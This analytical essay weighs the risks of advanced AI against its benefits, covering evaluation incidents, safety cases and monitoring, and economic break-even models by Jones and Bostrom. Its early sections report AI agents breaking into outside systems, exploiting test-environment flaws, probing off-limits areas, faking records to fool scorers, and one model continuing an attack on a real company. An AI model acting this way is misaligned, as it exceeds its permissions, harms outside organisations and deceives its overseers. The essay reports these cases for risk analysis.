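Even this trial measures only one step. It leaves out how many people would try to make a weapon, whether they could obtain what they needed, and how many people would die if they succeeded. The result may also be out of date, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and later models may help more. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for a permanent loss of control, because one possible outcome is the catastrophe itself.

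### Faults in the tests, or a warning?

Sceptics can point out that the testers created much of the problem. To measure the models' full capabilities, they had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (giving the model the right aims). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules.

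In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario". The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and some of them are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that giving its agents the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its original level.

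These are good reasons not to apply the test rates to ordinary use, but they don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI found that some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents if a system is widely used. If 5% of test runs led to a break-in and safeguards cut that to 0.05%, a million runs would produce 500 break-ins. Faulty instructions and impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories.

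The claim that the developers found and contained the problem is harder to accept. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to agents in an evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. They took the affected system offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began to exploit a different flaw.

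Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. By then many of the agents had already stopped, for reasons METR could not establish. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI was faster, stopping its test within about an hour of the alert, though the activity had begun three days earlier. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

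A greater worry is that rates measured now may not hold for more capable systems. OpenAI's review found that during one of the training runs behind its main model, the model increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment, partly because training sometimes rewarded it for this. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. Developers want agents that can work for longer, so this behaviour could become more common as the technology improves.

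Anthropic's incidents point the other way. The oldest model involved recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that everything was a simulation. The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents in different circumstances can't establish a trend, and it thinks even the newest model should have stopped sooner.

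Better systems might also be harder to measure. METR found that agents had created false records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But if later agents did this well, a low rate of recorded misbehaviour could mean either that they behaved better or that they hid their misbehaviour better. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

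### Verbal risk levels and safety cases

Developers must judge from evidence like this whether a model is safe enough to use. They publish many of these judgements in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and they may grade the risk in words. If a developer's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour rises from "very low" to "low", readers learn that the developer thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much. "Very low" might mean one in a million or one in two hundred. When the gains from building advanced AI are small and the break-even risk is 0.5%, those two readings could support opposite decisions.

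A rating also covers only one model at a time. If each of ten successive models carried an independent 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the risk from the whole series would be almost 5%. A government deciding whether to allow further development needs to know the total risk, which it can't calculate from cards that describe each model's risk only as "low".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might argue, for example, that its agents rarely attempt anything unauthorised, that a monitoring system catches most attempts, and that staff can stop the ones it catches. Critics can then examine each claim and the evidence for it.

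Such an argument can include probabilities, but its structure doesn't supply them. Suppose agents attempt something dangerous in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 100. The chance that a run contains an undetected attempt is then one in 100,000, provided that the monitor catches clever attempts as reliably as clumsy ones. If the agents most inclined to break the rules are also the best at evading the monitor, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

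A safety case can also fail because of something its writers did not anticipate. On 7 July, OpenAI could have correctly argued that it had found and repaired the flaw in its test environment, but the agents found another flaw a day later. A developer could add an allowance for unknown flaws, but it would have to rely on judgement to set its size.

A safety case doesn't need to give an exact probability if it can show convincingly that the risk is below the break-even level. This seems achievable for a limited system whose developers can test the safeguards many times. It is much harder for a system more capable than any that exists, because the evidence would have to come from weaker systems and the argument would depend on the stronger one behaving the same way.

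## Formal models of how much risk the benefits could justify

A developer can show that a risk is below the break-even level only if somebody has worked out that level. The examples so far have used invented numbers, such as 45 or 5,000, for the gains from advanced AI. Some economists and philosophers instead derive these gains from assumptions about how much people value wealth and long life. Their models are a good way to test the gains condition, because a person who cares less about rising above the assured minimum has a lower break-even risk.

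In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses such a model to work out when a society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. He wants to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, and doesn't claim to settle whether to shut AI down.

### How much is more wealth worth?

Jones starts from US estimates of the value of life, which imply that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If we set the value of death at 0 and measure value in years of present consumption, a year of life today is worth 6.

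He then has to assume how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with gamma, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

If gamma is 2, a year in which people consume *c* times as much as they do now is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year at present consumption is therefore worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. For any gamma above 1, extra consumption can add at most 1/(gamma − 1).

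This puts a ceiling on the break-even risk. Suppose AI either kills everyone, with probability *p*, or makes everyone infinitely rich. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*) × (6 + 1/(gamma − 1)) = 6, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + 6 × (gamma − 1)).

The break-even risk is therefore 1/7 (about 14%) when gamma is 2 and 1/13 (about 8%) when gamma is 3. The table gives the same calculation for smaller increases in wealth.

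| If AI goes well, consumption | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doubles | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| rises without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

These figures are a simplified illustration, not Jones's own results. They assume that people would never get richer without AI, whereas Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway. For infinite wealth, his formula multiplies the one above by a factor that, on his assumptions, is one half when gamma is 2 and one third when gamma is 3. The break-even risks then fall to 7.1% and 2.6%, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of what people want from AI's wealth, so they have less reason to accept the risk.

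With a gamma of 1, by contrast, the value of wealth has no ceiling, so a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses gammas above 1.

If gamma is 3 and AI brings nothing except wealth, the gains condition comes fairly close to holding, because life is already worth 6 and infinite wealth would add only 0.5. The break-even risk of 2.6% is also within the range of experts' estimates, so maximin might be useful in this kind of case. But a chooser who would accept a 2% risk still cares somewhat about the gains, whereas under maximin she would accept no risk. Gamma would have to be almost 170 to lower the simple formula's ceiling to 0.1%, which is close to the infinite risk aversion that economists accused Rawls of requiring.

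The condition is also harder to meet for poor people. If gamma is 2, a year of life at a quarter of average American consumption is worth 7 − 4 = 3. Infinite wealth would raise that to 7, so the break-even risk would be 57%, compared with 14% for an average American. This assumes that the same formula applies to rich and poor people, but Jones makes the general point that poor people would be more willing to take such gambles. An assured minimum that satisfies an average American may be much less satisfactory to most of the world's people.

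### What if AI also makes people live longer?

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. The table therefore gives Jones's break-even risks if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He uses a gamma of 1.01 in the first row because his formula requires a value above 1.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
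| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than the difference between fast growth and infinite wealth, because extra consumption loses its value quickly while extra years of life in this model do not.

Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate, as a calculation without growth shows. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, after allowing for births, plus the death rate, which makes a total of 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it. A constant stream of good years is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 years without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, with it. With a risk *p* from AI, the two options are equally good when 67 × (1 − *p*) = 50, so even someone with no use for more money would accept a risk of up to 25%.

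Jones's model therefore supports the gains condition only if AI does little for health. Someone who wants to use maximin would have to argue that AI won't lengthen life much, or that people don't much want longer lives. The first claim could be true. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, the same calculation would give 5%.

In the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society can only adopt AI or never adopt it. Jones accepts that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden's extension of the model adds the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

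### Spending money to reduce the risk

A society could also develop AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares such spending with the response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

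The best amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also tries ten million random combinations of assumptions, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of the combinations, usually because the risk is low and the spending ineffective.

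These calculations put no value on future generations. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, the 15.8% in the main example rises to 29.5%.

This is a good argument for precaution, but it doesn't rely on maximin. Society keeps AI's benefits, so the argument doesn't require them to be small. Maximin would count against the spending, since the worst outcome with it would be extinction after ten years of lower consumption. The argument also depends on how large the risk is. On Jones's other assumptions, his approximate formula implies that no spending is worthwhile if the risk over the decade is below about 0.3%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk at 0.12% for the rest of the century, so the formula would justify no spending on their estimate.

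### Bostrom's risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the risk of extinction from AI a subject of academic study, calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a very large risk could be worth taking. He thinks building superintelligence is better compared to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it than to Russian roulette, a common comparison.

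He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

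If a successful launch extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. Later in the paper, Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts for 3% less than the one before. If we apply that rate to the choice between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as it is now, the break-even risk rises to 72%. These are still large risks, but they depend heavily on how much people alive today value the distant future.

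A person might also value her 900th year less than her 50th. Bostrom allows for this with another gamma, which applies to years of life instead of consumption. Research in health economics suggests a value of about 0.26, which means that the value of each extra year falls much more slowly than the value of extra money does in Jones's model. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lifespans and leave out discounting, a gamma of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. But the research covers ordinary human lifespans, so applying its estimate to a life of 1,400 years is a guess.

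### When is it worth waiting?

Bostrom thinks the more realistic choice is when to launch superintelligence. Waiting allows researchers to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. His basic model balances the two.

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Someone who survives the launch can expect to live another 1/*m*₁ years.

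Waiting for a year has two benefits. The risk falls by about *kp*, which is worth *kp*/*m*₁ years of life, and people also get one more year of ordinary life. The cost is that a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch and lose their chance of a much longer life, which was worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

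(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

If *k* is 0.1, this risk is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would make the launch about two percentage points safer, but about 2% of people would die during that year and lose the chance of a long life. If the risk is 50% today, it takes about nine and a half years to fall to 19%. Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same answer by calculus, with the rule rearranged to give the number of years: (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *p*₀ is today's risk and ln is the natural logarithm.

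The table applies the rule to other rates of progress.

| Yearly rate of safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 50% | Wait if the risk is now 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.7 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 11% | 7.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |

In this model, the wait before launch is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If research hardly reduces the risk, there is little point in waiting for it, and if it reduces the risk quickly, the work is soon done. Slow progress is therefore a reason to launch earlier. It favours never launching only if the risk is above 97%, which is high enough that launching would shorten people's lives on average.

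Bostrom makes the model more realistic by supposing that progress on safety is fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his examples, it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. So even a model favourable to AI supports some precaution, but not an early or permanent halt.

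The rule's answer also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk is 50% and *k* is 0.1, someone with about ten years left should want to launch almost immediately, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about thirteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and often less time to wait. Maximin might therefore favour hurrying when used as a standard of fairness, although it favours never launching when used as a rule of choice.

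### Is the assured minimum good enough?

Bostrom argues that stopping AI development would not be safe, though people who want to stop it sometimes speak as if it would be. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", meaning that everyone now alive will eventually die of something.

Maximin still favours a ban. If the outcomes are the fates of everyone now alive, the worst result of a ban is that they live for another 40 years on average, which is better than the worst result of building superintelligence, that they all die at once. But for the same reason, maximin would require the heart patient to refuse every operation that might kill him, even if he would otherwise die within months and the operation had a 99% chance of curing him. Few patients would refuse such an operation, because they care very much about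 living longer than a few months.

The challenge is therefore to the gains condition. Many people may find an assured minimum of an ordinary human life and death satisfactory, but many others may not, particularly if they or their children are ill. Maximin favours a ban only when we apply it to humanity as a whole. Any individual could die tomorrow of a heart attack whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, so her worst outcome is the same either way and maximin gives her no guidance.

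A defender of maximin could answer that a normal lifespan is enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. Suppose someone values all the time beyond her next 40 years only as much as one extra year. Her break-even risk is then 1 − 40/41, or about 2%, and she comes close to meeting the gains condition.

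Bostrom rejects the full cup view because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but much weaker evidence of how they would value a thousand more years or what risk to everyone else they would accept to get them.

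### Would people accept the gamble?

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he expects that most people would think it mad to ask.

If Häggström is right that people would refuse even a 1% risk, their break-even risk is below 1%, much lower than in any of Bostrom's examples. They might refuse because they care little about living for a thousand years, which would support the gains condition. They might want the extra years but be horrified by the end of humanity, which would support the outcomes condition instead. Or they might not believe that anyone could offer them such a long life. A survey could try to separate these reasons, but Häggström is guessing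 how people would answer.

He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This objection is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on maximin or on the size of the gains. Even if launching superintelligence would increase everyone's life expectancy, a few developers might have no right to decide for everyone else, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient. The objection would no longer apply if most people agreed to the risk. A ban would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, including some who might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

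Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. By this measure, killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest would be an improvement, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

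A defender of the model could say that it only measures life expectancy and doesn't show that an action is permissible. Deliberately killing people to benefit others may be wrong even when it raises the average, and the result would be far less equal than if everyone had faced the same risk. Critics can reply that the model's gamble, a 97% chance of extinction, is worse in one important way, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas a surviving 3% of humanity could rebuild and have descendants. Jones acknowledges a version of this problem in his own model, where the certain death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the break-even risk.

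Both models also treat catastrophe as the end of life and leave out anything worse. If a failed launch led to permanent enslavement, for example, and that were as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, the break-even risk in Bostrom's basic calculation would be about 49% instead of 97%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but if they are realistic, the case that AI meets the outcomes condition is stronger.

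### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's most important omission is the future of humanity. He says he is leaving the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, for later work. Häggström isn't satisfied with this, and thinks Bostrom can defend his conclusions as mere calculations when challenged, while readers take them as advice. Bostrom does warn that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but he also sums it up in a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which sounds like advice.

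Bostrom's own earlier work gives the best reason to doubt that advice. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that even a very long delay in technological development could be worthwhile if it made existential catastrophe slightly less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only one hundred-millionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing the whole future by more than a millionth of a percentage point. A reduction of one full percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this argument as the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from other policy questions.

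The 2003 argument and the 2026 model are compatible because they count different people. People alive today would lose a great deal from a ten-year delay, since many of them would die during it, but people born in a thousand years would lose almost nothing, provided that someone eventually builds superintelligence safely.

We can combine the two by adding future generations to the timing rule. Suppose *f* is the number of future generations we care about, each as large and long-lived as the people who survive the launch. A catastrophe would prevent all of them from existing, but a delay would not. The rule for a decision made today then becomes, roughly, to launch if the risk is below

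(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*(1 + *f*)).

With *k* at 0.1, the 19% from the original rule falls to 11% if we count one future generation, about 2% if we count ten, and 0.2% if we count a hundred. So a person could want a much longer wait than Bostrom recommends without believing in a billion-year future, but only if she thinks that preventing people from existing is a serious loss. People who hold one common version of the person-affecting view disagree, because they think nobody is worse off when a possible person is never born.

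Counting future people helps the case for a pause much more than the case for a permanent ban. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, future generations lose its benefits too. Jones finds that when AI doesn't lower the death rate, giving the future more weight reduces the break-even risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% (with a gamma of 2). When AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from about 30% to over 90%, because an enormous number of future people would live longer. The only choices in his model are to adopt AI or never adopt it, so the model doesn't include the option of waiting until AI is safer.

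The impersonal view therefore makes the outcomes condition easier to meet, but it makes the gains condition even harder to meet if the choice is a permanent ban.

### The models need probabilities

None of these models can justify maximin, because they all multiply outcomes by their probabilities. We can calculate a break-even risk without knowing the actual risk, but to use it we need an estimate or a range for the actual risk.

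One of Jones's examples shows how much can depend on that estimate. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries some risk of extinction for each year society uses it. If gamma is 1 and the yearly risk is 1%, society should use AI for forty years. People become 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start. Jones says these two values are "completely made up". If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 2%, society can't use the model to decide between forty years of AI and none.

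In one version of Bostrom's model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns about it from safety tests. She begins by treating seven levels of risk as equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Their average is 50%, so although she is supposed to be ignorant of the risk, she starts by acting as if the chance of catastrophe were one half. If the list had included 0.01% and 0.1% instead of 95% and 99%, the average would have been about 22%. The model shows how tests can improve a decision, but we can't use it to choose the starting estimate of risk.

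The break-even risk also depends on how likely the benefits are. Bostrom gets 97% by assuming that everyone who survives the launch gets the much longer life. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and people otherwise live as long as they do now, life expectancy after a safe launch is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%. If the chance is 1%, these fall to about 54 years and 25%. Someone who says that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe will probably find it equally hard to estimate the chance that AI will cure ageing.

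## Estimates of the benefits a pause would forgo

Jones and Bostrom assume a benefit from advanced AI, such as growth of 10% a year or a lifespan of 1,400 years, and then calculate what risk it could justify. Other economists have tried to estimate the benefits. Their figures for AI's effect on growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year, so the gains condition could be easy or impossible to meet. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

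The only benefits a pause on advanced AI would certainly forgo are those of more advanced systems. Society would keep what existing systems deliver now, and most of what they will deliver later as more firms adopt them and learn to use them well. Some figures that could be mistaken for estimates of what a pause would forgo are estimates of what existing systems will deliver as they spread.

Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that its help had sped the tasks up by about 80%. Anthropic concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade, which would leave workers about 20% more productive than they would otherwise be.

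According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, Anthropic's estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI and leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut the estimate by about half to account for Claude's failures. Of the tasks that companies sent it automatically, Claude succeeded at roughly 60% of those under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. Anthropic also sells Claude, which it used as the judge. Even if the original figure is right, it doesn't count against a pause, because it assumes that AI will not improve for ten years.

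### What AI has changed so far

Software developers were among the first to adopt AI widely, so their work gives an early measure of its effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

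Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work without supervision, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of them.

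The study by Demirer and colleagues wasn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on coding tools that don't use AI. They could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gain may be.

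The pattern suggests that people have become the bottleneck, because they still have to review the code and decide what to release. If firms can fix this by reorganising their work, the missing gains can come from existing systems even during a pause, but if only a more capable AI can take over the reviewing, a pause will prevent those gains. Demirer and colleagues expect both reorganisation and more capable AI to matter.

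Elsewhere in the economy, AI has much further to spread. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises research for the European Central Bank in which about three quarters of large euro-area firms used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. It also notes an estimate that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. Existing AI systems could keep producing new benefits throughout a ten-year pause.

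### The low estimates

The best-known low estimate is the economist Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024. As Cunningham describes it, Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumes that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, which cuts total labour costs by about 1.2%. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so he estimates a smaller rise in total productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital), of at most 0.71% over the decade.

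The result depends heavily on the inputs. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68% a year, about ten times as much. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses newer experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, assumes that models keep improving, and estimates 20% over ten years. It multiplies by an average productivity boost of 175%, which may be too high. If that means a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the same work takes 64% less time, and using 64% in the formula instead would reduce the result to about 7%.

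In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu rules out gains from better science because they might not arrive within ten years. Cowen says that if they come in years ten to fifteen, the paper is misleading even if its claims are literally true. For the gains condition, this omission matters more than any of the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu estimates AI's near-term effect on the economy's present tasks, which depends mostly on how existing systems spread, so his figure could be exactly right even if advanced AI would be worth a great deal.

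*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more relevant low estimate. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. Economists gave only a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. When asked to assume that scenario, they forecast growth of 3.5% by 2050 (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026), compared with 2.4% in 2025.

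If growth were 3.5% instead of 2.4% for 25 years, Americans would end up about 31% richer than otherwise. That gain is large, but in the simple version of Jones's model with a gamma of 2, it would justify a risk of only about 4%. These economists could be wrong, since there has never been an economy in which machines outperform people at most work.

### Growth without bottlenecks

*GATE* (2025), a model built by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, produces far larger gains. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Economic growth reaches between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

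Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised to find that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. When they assumed that investors were uncertain, that developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never found new tasks, growth was still 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho don't take the model's exact figures seriously. They call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the cost of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. The model also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, and that software can replace workers without needing robots. They conclude only that it is unreasonable to be very confident either that explosive growth will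 happen or that it won't.

In other models, automated research produces fast growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Better software then speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more of it. Within six years the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth has no limit. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, but might not if they did only the research.

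Jones now thinks the gains from AI will come slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the tasks in an economy as links in a chain. Unlimited output of some tasks is of little use if people must still do the others at their old speed. When they assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last of the weak links.

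Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this assumption explains most of the gap between the two camps. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI makes some tasks free and instant while people carry on with the rest as before, the standard formula multiplies output by

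(1/share of tasks left to people)^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity and is less than 1. The table applies this formula to three values. The lowest is Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software, and the highest is GATE's default for the whole economy.

| Tasks that AI makes free | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 times the output | 2 times | 2.9 times |
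| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 35 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | about 1,200 times |

Two people can agree that AI will take over 90% of all tasks and still disagree about whether output will double or rise 35-fold. The calculation slightly understates AI's effect, since displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks and speed them up. The last few tasks matter so much because going from 90% to 99% adds more to output than all the automation before it, in every column, and at 100% there is no limit.

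### The clinical trial as a weak link

Many people value advanced AI mainly for the medical advances it could bring, rather than for wealth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the predicted gains, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thought life expectancy might double to 150.

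Testing is the obvious weak link. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials prove safe and effective, and most efforts to use AI in biology aim to raise that figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. An AI that found drugs instantly and doubled their success rate would give us twice as many cures from the same number of trials, but each cure would still take eight years to test.

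Amodei's forecast could still come true if researchers ran many more trials at once. But AI needs data from early human trials before it can design good drugs, so some of the work has to happen in sequence. Amodei accepts a limit of this kind, and Lockwood quotes him as "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

His forecast also gives an estimate of how long people would wait for the same medicines without advanced AI, a question Arbel and colleagues left open. If biologists would take 50 to 100 years and AI would take 5 to 10, a permanent ban would delay this progress by roughly 45 to 90 years. That is a much smaller loss than never getting the medicines, but most people alive today would die before the delay ended. The delay would be shorter if existing AI systems speed up research, as they may already be doing.

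### Is the gains condition met?

The benefits forgone depend on how long a pause lasts. Suppose that advanced AI is ready now and the economy would grow by 2.4% a year without it. The table shows how much lower average income would be at the end of a pause if AI would otherwise have raised growth to 3.5%, as the economists forecast for 2050, or to 12%, as in Potlogea and Ho's cautious version of GATE.

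| Length of pause | If AI means 3.5% growth | If AI means 12% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 0.5% lower | 4% lower |
| Ten years | 10% lower | 59% lower |
| Permanent, measured after 25 years | 23% lower | 89% lower |

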